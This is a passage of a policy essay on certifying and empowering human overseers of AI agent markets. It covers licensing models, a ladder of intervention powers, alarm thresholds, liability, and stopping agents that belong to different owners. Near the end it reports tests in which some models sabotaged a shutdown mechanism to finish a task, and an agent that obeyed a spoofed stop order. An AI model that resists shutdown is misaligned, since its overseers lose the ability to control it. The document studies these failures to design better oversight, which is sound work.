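| Renewal | Six-year licence, with an operating test every year | Unit endorsement for at most three years | Yearly training for assistants, with no renewal date for the supervisor |

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to determine operators' qualifications (NRC, 2025). Training and examining overlap. Plants can prepare examination material for the NRC's approval, and each plant develops its own requalification programme, which the NRC also approves. The rule, as published by FindLaw, limits that programme to 24 months and requires a written examination as well as the annual operating test. Under the conditions published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, operators need a medical examination every two years. Those who have worked too few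 shifts must spend 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers, before they work alone again.

Air traffic control separates general skill from local knowledge more clearly. Under EU Regulation 2015/340, a controller earns a rating for a type of control, such as directing aircraft near an airport, and then an endorsement for a particular unit. Unit assessors watch the candidate handle live traffic and may use a simulator for procedures that didn't arise. An endorsement can lapse if the controller doesn't use it for a set period of at most 90 days. Controllers also need conversion training when their working environment changes.

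Germany has the newest regime and the one closest to AI agents. A technical supervisor can remotely switch off a vehicle's autonomous driving or approve a manoeuvre. The requirements are in a transport ministry regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), which lawmakers amended in May 2026. Supervisors need a degree or a state technician's qualification in a listed field such as electrical or vehicle engineering. They must show a criminal record certificate, and they can't have more than three driving penalty points. Assistants need three years of transport experience and must pass a practical test at the manufacturer every year.

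The vehicle's operator appoints these supervisors, who receive no personal licence. The authority checks their papers when it approves the area where the vehicle will drive. The operator must report any change of staff at once, and the authority must revoke the approval if the staff no longer meet the requirements. This gives the operator a strong reason to employ qualified people, but it leaves the supervisor dependent on the firm they supervise. The manufacturer, which knows the vehicle best, both trains and tests the assistants. If a market for AI agents copied this arrangement, agent developers would decide who was fit to stop their agents.

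Failure rates are a poor way to compare the three. Nuclear plants select and train candidates before putting them forward, so a high pass rate may reflect the selection. Trainee air traffic controllers can drop out in basic training or months later at their unit. The German regulation does not provide for a central examination that could produce a national pass rate. A scheme for overseers should publish how many people start the course, leave, fail each part and pass on a retake, because a single pass rate could hide most of this.

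### A licence for a system that keeps changing

An agent market can get new agents, a new monitor and new forms of fraud within months, while a reactor's control room may stay much the same for years. The most useful licensing feature to copy is therefore the split between a general rating and a local endorsement. The general rating should cover skills such as tracing a payment or questioning an alarm, and the endorsement should cover the blind spots of a particular monitor.

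Supervised work after an absence carries over too, as does practice with simulated faults, provided that the certification body keeps writing new ones. Long lists of accepted degrees don't carry over well, because nobody yet knows which degree produces good overseers. The NRC can excuse applicants from its tests if they have extensive experience at a comparable plant within the past two years, according to CustomsMobile's *Waiver of examination and test requirements*. Similar waivers would be riskier for overseers, because the agents they watched two years ago had quite different abilities.

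These terms are a reasonable starting point:

- The general certificate lasts three years, and renewal requires a new simulator test.
- The endorsement for a particular market lasts one year.
- An overseer who has not worked for 90 days spends 40 hours beside a colleague before working alone.
- Before the monitor changes to a new model, each overseer takes the half-day course and passes a short test on the new model's errors.

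The market should postpone the change of monitor until enough overseers have passed the exam on the new one. Otherwise every endorsement could lapse at once, when overseers are least familiar with the monitor.

The certification body should suspend an overseer who hides a financial interest in a supervised firm, leaks the conditions that trigger an intervention, falsifies a record or works while unfit. It should not suspend someone for mistakenly stopping an agent in good faith, because overseers would then learn not to intervene. It also should not suspend an overseer for missing one planted incident, because even someone who catches 90% of them has a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten.

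Supervised firms may complain about an overseer, but the decision to suspend must stay with the certification body, which can't delegate it under ISO/IEC 17024. The body should normally give the overseer notice and a hearing first, and suspend immediately only when waiting would be dangerous. An immediate suspension needs a quick appeal and a deadline. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from an association of German technology companies, asks for similar steps before an authority suspends a vehicle's operating permit. Overseers should get at least as much protection because their livelihoods are at stake.

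### AI credentials in late 2026

Several organisations already certify people to work on AI governance. A founder might hope to adopt one of these credentials instead of inventing another.

IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. Its multiple-choice examination covers how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. In 2025 ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit credential for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Its examination, also multiple-choice, covers AI governance and risk, AI operations and audit techniques. Candidates in either examination may have to answer questions about human oversight or incidents, but they don't have to supervise a running system.

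Other schemes concern ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Training companies train and examine auditors who check organisations against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits and issue certificates, including the competence of their auditors. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for these bodies. This accreditation can show that a firm is fit to audit management systems, but not that a person can spot price-fixing among agents.

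| Credential or scheme | What it tests | Live supervision or intervention |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Knowledge of AI, law and governance | No |
| ISACA's AI audit credential | Knowledge of AI risk, operations and auditing | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 auditor courses | Planning and carrying out an audit of a management system | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Competence of audit bodies and their auditors | No |
| UK assurance profession | Nothing yet; its first skills framework is in preparation | Undecided, but the focus is on assessment |

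The UK government is trying to build a profession of AI assurance, which means assessing whether AI systems are safe and work as intended. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people already work in the field. It found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, issued any of them, though the issuers may be accredited by another country's body.

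The government considered certifying people, certifying the methods they use and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people, but judged that creating a regulated profession immediately might be premature, because there was no agreement on which skills the work requires. It suggested auditing as the first specialism, because that part of the market is relatively mature.

In June 2026 a consortium began the preparatory work under BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT. Its members include UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research organisation) and the national standards body. In its first year it is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a list of the information that assessors need from their clients. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's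 industry group, describes these as the groundwork for a later certification scheme. The consortium has not yet decided whether practitioners should have certificates or only entries on a register.

The AIGP might replace the part of the overseers' written test on law, and the British code of ethics could supply rules on conflicts of interest. The British list of information requirements may be even more useful, because overseers also depend on records that firms are reluctant to share. But a founder who hired people on these credentials alone would not know how they behave when a monitor raises no alert and an agent is arguing its case.

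### Objections to licensing

Licensing excludes some people who would do the job well. Critics have made this complaint about the German rules from the start. Bitkom (2022) objected to a draft that required technical qualifications even of people who only helped a supervisor with a large fleet. The current regulation requires assistants to have experience instead. In 2026 the association said that similar requirements for maintenance managers were creating an artificial shortage of skilled staff, and proposed vocational training plus a manufacturer's course. Bitkom represents companies that would save money under looser rules. It also blames the slow progress of driverless services in Germany on many other causes, above all inconsistent local approvals.

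A scheme can answer much of the complaint by testing what people can do and letting them prepare however they like. ISO/IEC 17024 already forbids undue financial barriers and compulsory membership of an association. The examination will still reject some good candidates, 70 of 700 in the example above. Lengthening the test is a better way to reduce that number than making it easier.

Bitkom also wants the law to let a company, with clearly assigned roles, serve as technical supervisor in place of a named person. This suits large services, since no single overseer is responsible for a market that runs day and night. But if only the company held a licence, it could staff a night shift with anyone. A market could require both a licence for the service, covering staffing and equipment, and certificates for the people who use the controls.

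Others object that a certificate records only what somebody knew on the day of the test. The British government raised a similar point about certifying assurance methods, calling certification a static process that could suggest experts agree when they don't. Short endorsements and tests before each change of monitor reduce the problem but can't remove it. Examiners also need time to learn about a new kind of failure, write a scenario and try it out, so part of the examination will always be out of date in a market that changes every three months.

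The most serious complaint, which follows from Green's criticism of oversight policies, is that a certificate can reassure customers even if the scheme's requirements have little to do with catching harmful deals. The only good reply is evidence, so the certification body should compare overseers' examination scores with how many planted incidents they later catch, and publish the result. If high scorers catch no more than low scorers, the examination isn't selecting better overseers and the scheme owner should replace it.

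Comparing exam scores with job performance leaves out the people who failed, because they never do the job. A test might be excellent at rejecting very weak candidates and still show no link between scores and performance among those who pass. To check how well the test screens people, the service could let some candidates who narrowly failed work beside a certified colleague, without access to the controls, and record what these candidates notice.

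## Which powers overseers should hold and when to use them

A certificate is useful only if the market's rules define what its holder may do. An overseer will hesitate to halt the whole market over one suspicious deal, and writing to the firm will often be too slow. An oversight service therefore needs several powers, with separate conditions for using each.

### Seven powers, from least to most disruptive

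Tomašev and colleagues propose a graduated response for automatic circuit breakers, starting with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents and ending with a pause of all non-essential activity. Overseers can also escalate in steps. The ladder below is one possible design, and a market should adjust the time limits once it knows how long its reviews take. A sub-market is one part of the market, such as all trade in commercial data. The appeal panel consists of people who did not work on the case.

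| Power | Who may use it | Evidence needed | Time limit | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See records | Any overseer on duty | None for contracts and payments; a stated reason for private messages | Until the case closes | An auditor, who samples the access log each month |
| Demand an explanation | Any overseer on duty | A specific question that the records raise | The owner has one hour if urgent, otherwise one working day | A senior overseer, if the owner objects |
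| Slow an agent | Any overseer or an automated monitor | An alarm or an unusual burst of activity | 1 hour, renewable once | The shift leader, before the shift ends |
| Hold a transaction | Any overseer | A chance of harm high enough to outweigh the delay | 24 hours | A senior overseer, within 4 hours |
| Suspend an agent | Two overseers, one of them senior | Original records that point to serious or repeated harm | 72 hours | The appeal panel, within 24 hours of a complaint |
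| Close a sub-market | Two senior overseers | Signs that suspending individual agents won't contain the harm | 4 hours | The appeal panel, the same day |
| Halt the market | The duty director and a senior overseer | A threat to the market as a whole | 1 hour, unless the panel extends it | The appeal panel at once, then a published report |

More disruptive powers require stronger evidence because they affect more firms that have done nothing wrong. An investigation of one agent may take three days, but the time limits don't rise with the level of disruption, because a market-wide halt costs every trader money from the first minute.

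An automated monitor may slow an agent because slowing is easy to undo. Tomašev and colleagues would also let some automated systems stop agents, since these systems can react much faster than people. A market could let each automated stop last a few minutes, until an overseer takes over.

A responsible person at the firm should provide explanations, with records to support them. An agent can produce a fluent account of its own conduct in seconds, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

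Suppose an overseer suspects that the data agent in the olive-oil purchase has sold "exclusive" use of its table twice. The overseer reads both contracts, asks the data firm whether the first customer agreed to share, and holds the second delivery until the firm answers. If the records show ten more double sales, two overseers suspend the agent. They would close the data sub-market only if many sellers were doing the same thing.

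The ladder contains no fines. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should deposit money before taking on high-stakes tasks, and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. An overseer who could take the deposit would be both investigator and judge, so the panel should decide whether an agent loses it.

### How likely the harm must be

Overseers usually have to act before they know whether an agent is doing harm. If they intervene and nothing was wrong, they have disrupted honest trade. If they wait and the harm was real, somebody suffers a loss they could have prevented. A simple calculation compares the two mistakes, where:

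- p is the chance that the harm is real
- C is the cost of a needless intervention
- L is the loss that an intervention would prevent

Intervening costs C when the harm isn't real, which is (1 − p) × C on average. Waiting costs L when the harm is real, or p × L on average. An overseer should therefore intervene when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose an incident would cost €5 million. If needlessly halting the market costs €100,000, a halt is justified when the probability of an incident exceeds 100,000 ÷ 5,100,000, or about 2%. If needlessly holding one transaction costs €1,000, the threshold for a hold is about 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000, so an overseer can be right to hold a deal that is almost certainly harmless.

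The formula assumes that an intervention costs nothing when the harm is real. If it costs C whether or not the harm is real, the threshold is C ÷ L, which is nearly the same as the formula's when L is much larger than C.

When several powers would prevent the same loss, overseers should use the cheapest. In this example, a 3% chance of harm is enough to justify a halt, but if holding one transaction would prevent the whole €5 million loss, a halt costs €99,000 more with no added benefit. Before using a stronger power, overseers should ask how much more harm it would prevent.

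### What an alarm is worth

Harmful cases are rare, so even a good alarm will usually be wrong. Imagine an alarm that catches 90% of incidents and goes off falsely in 5% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 is an incident, 100,000 cases would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

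Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are right. That is far above the 0.02% threshold for a hold, but just below the 2% threshold for a halt.

The total costs also favor holding transactions over halting the market. Holding a transaction after every alarm would prevent €450 million in losses, if each hold works, and waste about €5 million on harmless cases. Halting the market after every alarm would prevent the same losses but waste almost €500 million.

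The alarm also lets about 95% of trade continue without delay. Without it, each transaction would have a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and under the formula overseers would hold them all. When the alarm doesn't go off, that chance falls to about 0.01%, which is below the threshold for a hold.

An overseer can use the time gained by a hold to look for better evidence. Suppose the bank's records contradict the agent's account in 80% of harmful cases and 4% of harmless ones. If the overseer finds a contradiction after an alarm, the chance of harm rises from 1.8% to about 26%, which would justify a halt if nothing milder would work. If the records agree, the chance falls to about 0.4%, which is still high enough to continue the hold while the overseer checks something else.

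Holds cost more the longer they last. If this one costs €1,000 an hour instead of €1,000 in total, it is worth starting after an alarm only if the overseer can settle the case within about 90 hours. If the bank's records agree with the agent's account, that limit drops to about 19 hours. A service with a long queue can therefore justify fewer holds than one that reviews cases promptly.

### What the calculation leaves out

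A small change in the incident rate would reverse the result for the halt. If incidents happened once in 800 cases instead of once in 1,000, 2.2% of alarms would be right, and halting the market after each one would be the better choice under the formula. Overseers of a new market won't know its incident rate that precisely. They can still use the formula by checking whether it leads to the same decision for every plausible value. If the chance of harm could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, holding the transaction is justified throughout that range, but halting the market is justified only in part of it. Overseers should then hold the transaction and look for evidence that would narrow the range.

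The formula also assumes that the intervention prevents the whole loss. If a late halt prevents only half of the €5 million loss, the threshold nearly doubles to 3.8%. Overseers who suspect harm should therefore consider how much of it they can still prevent. When agents belong to different owners, that depends partly on how the overseers carry out the stop.

Irreversible harm is hard to capture in L. An overseer can release a held table a day later, but can't take back a producer's secret once a competitor has seen it. Waiting for more evidence is therefore safer after a hold than before one. Some harms, such as a death or the collapse of a market that a whole region depends on, have no price that everyone would accept. For these, the scheme owner should set fixed rules in advance instead of asking an overseer to estimate L on the spot.

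The answer also depends on whose losses count. In the olive-oil purchase, a day's delay might cost the wholesaler €40, while disclosure might cost the producer €20,000. Counting the producer's loss gives a threshold of 0.2%. If the overseer counted only the €200 at stake between the buyer and the seller, the threshold would be about 17%, and the overseer would probably let the sale go through. Market rules should define L to include losses to people outside the deal.

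Finally, traders will respond to the rule. A seller who knows that an easily raised alarm leads to a hold could raise one against a rival just before an important deadline. Frequent halts could also drive honest firms to a less supervised market, which would add to the direct losses from each halt. Overseers should record who raised each alarm and how often that source has been wrong.

### What the law provides

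The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight of AI. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the provider must build in the controls, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "competence, training and authority".

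These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

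Even after those dates, the Act won't create market overseers. The list of those it covers begins with providers who put AI systems or models on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Articles 14 and 26(2) place duties on the provider and deployer of each high-risk system. An agent that buys data about olive oil probably isn't high-risk. If it were, the wholesaler, the consultancy and the data firm would each have to oversee their own agent, but none would have authority over the others, because "authority" in Article 26(2) means authority inside the deployer's organisation.

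The Act doesn't require a certificate either. The Omnibus also rewrote the AI literacy duty, which covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The Omnibus gives the European Commission's AI Office strong powers over certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can demand information, order access to a system and an explanation of it, require a firm to keep its data, and inspect premises. It can also order a firm to correct a breach and charge a daily penalty until the firm complies. These powers resemble parts of the ladder, but they exist to enforce the Act, not to supervise trade minute by minute. Before making a formal finding of non-compliance, the office must send the firm its preliminary findings, a process that would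 take too long to stop a bad deal.

The AI Office may also appoint independent outside experts to help with monitoring. A founder might seek that role for trained overseers, since it would give them legally backed access to evidence. But the Omnibus does not give these experts a stop power of their own.

Singapore's framework, which the government launched in January 2026, is much more specific about agents, but it is voluntary. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes it as a set of guidelines. The May 2026 version advises organisations to require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If the approvers are unreachable, the agent should not go ahead. The framework also suggests asking reviewers for a written reason in high-risk cases, and tracking how often they override an agent and how long they take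 to review its actions.

One of its case studies shows how a firm can decide in advance which actions need a person. Dayos, a software company, let an agent handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
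|---|---|---|
| Low harm and easy to undo, such as password resets | 60% | Act after the user confirms, with a review of a sample every two weeks |
| Moderate harm, such as failed connections between systems | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| Severe harm and hard to undo, such as security changes | 10% | Nothing |

A market could use the same three questions to sort transactions. However, Dayos had authority over its own agent and staff, and the framework is written for organisations with that kind of authority. IMDA recognises that pricing agents from different organisations might watch one another and settle on higher prices, but it does not create a body that could intervene.

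Germany's technical supervisors have a legal power to stop driverless vehicles, but only the ones they are responsible for. A market overseer needs power over agents that belong to strangers, and without a new law, the most practical source of that power is a contract. Each firm would accept the ladder as a condition of entry and give the market the technical means to enforce it. The contract can't bind people outside the market, and a court may refuse to enforce terms it considers unfair.

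### Shutting down reactors and stopping unsafe work

Some industries already let individuals stop expensive operations. In a US nuclear plant, the licensed operator at the controls has the authority and duty to shut down the reactor if they judge it unsafe, or if an automatic shutdown should have happened and didn't. They don't need a manager's permission. Federal rules also allow a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public, provided at least a licensed senior operator approves. Restarting is harder, because staff must first find out why the reactor stopped and confirm it is safe to run.

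Stop-work authority extends to people without a licence. US rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to let everyone on a facility stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. Anyone who receives the order must obey immediately. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority over work there decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be in writing.

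In both industries, stopping is easier than restarting. This suits cases where a needless stop does far less harm than an accident, as is usually true of a hold. One worried overseer should be able to impose a hold without debate, and a more senior person should decide any dispute about ending it early.

The comparison with reactors and oil platforms is weaker for a market-wide halt. An operator there knows what a safe stop looks like. A market may contain agents belonging to thousands of owners, and some of those agents may be ordering medicine or paying wages when the halt begins. It is also hard to define "non-essential" activity at short notice. The right to halt a whole market should therefore stay with a few senior people, even if everyone can report a danger.

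A market could still use the wider right for small decisions. It might let anyone who would be harmed by a deal pause it for one hour, including a producer who sees its own secret for sale. Participants who repeatedly made groundless claims would lose the right.

The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island is also a reason to limit what overseers can switch off. Operators there cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, because misleading instrument readings caused them to misjudge how much water the reactor held. An overseer who trusts a faulty display could make a similar mistake by cancelling a circuit breaker. Overseers should therefore be able to add a safeguard alone but need a second person's agreement to remove one.

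### Preventing abuse and correcting mistakes

Anyone who can stop trade can sell that power or misuse it. An overseer could delay a competitor's bid to help a friend, and a government could order the service to suspend agents that work for its critics. *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the logs, permissions and stop controls people need to restrain AI systems would also be an excellent tool of domination. It concludes that such controls should be open to independent checks and legal challenge, and that no single authority should hold them all.

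Nguyen's essay states a principle but gives few operating details. Spreading control among several bodies also makes it slower, which matters when agents can complete thousands of deals in a minute. A two-person rule divides control on a smaller scale. The AI Act contains one for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

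Requiring two overseers to approve a suspension reduces wrongful suspensions but also blocks some justified ones. Suppose each overseer would support 90% of justified suspensions and 10% of unjustified ones. If they judge independently, both will support 81% of justified suspensions and only 1% of unjustified ones. The second overseer will often follow the first, so each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

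The service can avoid most of the delay by letting a single overseer suspend an agent for 15 minutes while a second reviews the case. If nobody answers, the suspension should continue until a reserve overseer responds, up to a fixed limit such as one hour. Without that limit, an overseer could keep a firm out of the market by making sure no colleague was available. The service should also choose the second overseer at random, so a corrupt overseer can't pick an ally.

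Every measure on the ladder should end automatically unless somebody renews it, citing new evidence or a specific check that is still under way. Otherwise, a firm may stay on hold only because overseers are too busy to look at its case again.

Firms need a way to appeal, but a full hearing before each hold would defeat the purpose of the hold. Under EU product-safety law, authorities must normally hear a company before they act against it, but in urgent cases they can act immediately and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The Omnibus applies the same procedure to the AI Office. An oversight service could use it for holds and suspensions, keeping each measure in place until the panel decides or the time limit expires.

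Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the conditions that trigger an intervention secret, but this can conflict with a fair appeal. A firm can't contest a suspension if it doesn't know the reason, but its agents could use a full explanation to avoid the next alarm. In AI Office cases, firms can see the file under negotiated terms that protect business secrets, but they can't see the authorities' internal documents. A market could similarly show the firm the records that count against it and let only the panel see how the alarm works.

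Compensation for needless holds is difficult because even a good policy will produce many of them. In the alarm example, 4,995 of the 5,085 holds affect harmless deals. Paying €1,000 for each of those would cost about €5 million, or €50 per case across all 100,000 cases. That may be acceptable when an incident costs €5 million, but it would be unreasonable in a market for €30 tables, where it would exceed the price of the goods.

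A reasonable scheme would pay nothing for a short hold, because all members accept occasional delays in return for a safer market. It would compensate a firm for a suspension that lasted more than a day and proved needless, unless the firm had prolonged the case by withholding records. The money should come from a levy on all members, because taking it from the overseers' budget would give them a reason to avoid justified interventions.

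The service should pay in full when an overseer abused the power, however long the measure lasted. It can then try to recover the money from the person responsible. Publishing the number of holds, their average length and the share the panel overturned would help outsiders spot a pattern of abuse. The number of needless holds alone would not help, because even an honest service will have many.

### Who takes the blame

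When an automated system fails, people often blame the person closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person with little real control who absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Early accounts of the Three Mile Island accident, one of her examples, concentrated on the operators' errors, although a misleading indicator had made an open valve appear closed.

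A later case shows how this can happen in court. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving and had done too little to keep its safety drivers attentive.

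Overseers of AI agents would be in a similar position. Each would be a named, licensed person, while responsibility for the agent may be split among a model developer, a software firm and several owners. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), which draws on the law and economics of delegation, argues that familiar monitoring and enforcement methods may not work well for agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. If others are hard to hold responsible, blaming the overseer becomes even more convenient.

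Blame also changes how overseers decide, as the threshold formula shows if C and L stand for the personal harm to the overseer. If a needless halt and a missed incident would damage the overseer's career equally, the overseer would be inclined to halt the market only when the chance of harm exceeded 50%, although the market would benefit from a halt at 2%. If managers punished only needless halts, overseers would be safest never halting, while punishing only missed incidents would make it safest to halt at every doubt.

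The service therefore needs to judge decisions by what the overseer could have known at the time. In the alarm example, about 98% of correct decisions to hold a transaction would turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who ranked overseers by how many of their holds uncovered real harm would penalize those who followed the rule. Reviewers would do better to check whether the overseer looked at the right records, estimated the risks sensibly, chose the mildest measure that would work and wrote down the reasons.

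Legal protection should follow the same test. A good-faith rule could shield overseers from personal claims if they stayed within their powers, had no hidden interest in the case and relied on the evidence reasonably available. It should cover decisions to wait as well as decisions to intervene, or overseers will choose whichever the law protects. It should not cover bribery, deliberate misuse or reckless disregard of obvious evidence. Protection from employer retaliation is a separate matter, since an overseer can lose a job without being sued.

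Financial regulation offers a precedent. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and its staff are generally not liable in damages for how they carry out their regulatory functions, unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights law. An Act of Parliament gives them that protection. A private service can ask market members to waive claims against individual overseers and can insure its staff, but it can't remove the rights of an outsider who suffers a loss.

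Immunity could make overseers careless and leave victims with nobody to sue, so it should protect only the individual overseer, not the organisations involved. The agent's owner should remain liable for harm the agent causes, even if an overseer failed to stop it. The oversight service should be liable for failures it could have prevented, such as a broken stop control, an overloaded shift or an alarm it knew was faulty. It would then have a financial reason to give its overseers workable powers, and couldn't satisfy its customers just by naming the person on duty.

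## Stopping agents that belong to different owners, and restarting them

An overseer with every power on the ladder may still fail to stop the harm, because the suspended agent may already have passed its work to other agents, signed contracts that other firms are acting on, or rented computers in a country where the suspension order has no force.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agent system, but none can stop all of it. Perez examined 40 sets of AI rules, including laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to a system already in operation. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system.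 Where a stop had been possible, agent systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of fraud or biased scoring mostly lacked someone with the authority. Reported incidents are not a random sample, so the 80% may not hold for AI harm in general.

### One stop order and four agents

Suppose the data agent in the olive-oil purchase pays €18 to a fourth agent, a collection agent that copies stock figures from producers' systems every hour. The four agents belong to four firms, and the collection agent runs on rented computers abroad. At 10:00 an overseer finds that the figures include a producer's confidential return and orders all work on the wholesaler's job to stop.

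| Agent | What the order achieves | What can still happen | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | The market blocks its account | The wholesaler opens another account and posts the job again | An identity tied to the owner |
| Research agent | It confirms that it has cancelled the report | The data agent fills the request it has already received | A record of delegated tasks |
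| Data agent | Its access key stops working | The collection agent uses a separate key that the data agent gave it | A way to revoke every key derived from the first |
| Collection agent | Nothing, because its owner is not a member of the market | It copies the figures again at 11:00 | A way to freeze the €18, and a contact at the hosting company |

Stopping agents starts with identifying their owners, because blocking one account achieves little if the owner has many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites security researchers who could trace more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Tomašev and colleagues would also require a verified legal owner for agents that other agents create.

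Existing certificate systems can cancel an agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it use a service, but *VERA* (2026) notes that they can't cancel a single delegation between two agents. An agent may also fail to notice that its permissions have changed. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a company cuts its buying agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

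Keys that expire quickly are a useful fallback, because an agent that can't renew its key loses access even if nobody can reach it. But if keys last 15 minutes and each agent in a chain issues the next one a fresh key just before its own expires, the fourth agent could keep its access for almost an hour (4 × 15 minutes). A rule that no key may outlast the key it came from limits the whole chain to 15 minutes.

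### Proving that the work has stopped

By 10:05 the overseer may have a cancellation receipt from the research agent, a revoked key and a report that the data agent's program has closed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that the work can continue despite all three. Two common protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to one another), treat cancellation as a request. A job that another company's system has already accepted may still run.

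Zhu and Wang propose retiring the authority behind a job and then having every service that could complete the work refuse anything that relies on that authority. In their small test, an action scheduled before the stop still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only retired the authority. The action was blocked when the receiving service also refused it. The test involved no outside companies, so it shows that the logic works but not that real services would cooperate.

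Zhu and Wang's method also covers shared agents. The collection agent may be gathering shipping times for another customer, with permission. Shutting it down would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running might let the olive-oil job continue under the other customer's name. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue only with work that the other customer's authority covers by itself.

An overseer should record each link as stopped, still running, or unknown. Zhu and Wang never count a lack of response as a successful stop. The collection agent's result is "unknown" until its owner or hosting company provides evidence. In the meantime, the overseer should warn the producer to change its passwords.

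Long chains need more than one control at each link. If a stop order works 95% of the time at each of four links, and failures are independent, the whole chain stops 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Adding a second, equally reliable and independent control at every link raises this to 99%. As with paired monitors, the gain is smaller if the two controls share a weakness, such as relying on the same incomplete list of agents.

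None of these controls should rely on the agent's willingness to stop. Perez cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial and do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Agents can also obey too easily. Perez also describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A stop order therefore needs a signature that the receiving service can verify.

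### Where to enforce the order

The overseer can send the order to several organisations. The speeds below are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared for such orders.

| Enforcement point | Speed | Reach | Collateral harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Under a second | Trade inside that market | Low for one agent, though its open deals stall |
| Payment service | Seconds for new payments | Every seller that uses the service | Honest suppliers go unpaid |
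| Identity registry | Seconds to hours, depending on how often others check it | Every market that relies on the registry | The agent's unrelated work stops too |
| Hosting company | Minutes to hours | Everything on the rented computers | Other software stops and records may be lost |
| Model provider | Minutes to hours | Every agent on the same account, or every user of the model | Potentially enormous |

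An order to a model provider can affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. Such an order may also fail to stop an agent, because the agent's owner can switch to another model.

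Payment controls are becoming more precise. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A bank could use this to block the agent while the person's card keeps working. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a signed record of what the user authorised. But freezing payments can't recover a leaked secret, and an agent with credit from its suppliers can keep working for a while.

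Identity systems are less mature. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the technical standards exist but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents across the open internet. Without a central provider, when a credential becomes invalid, nobody can reliably tell everyone who might check it.

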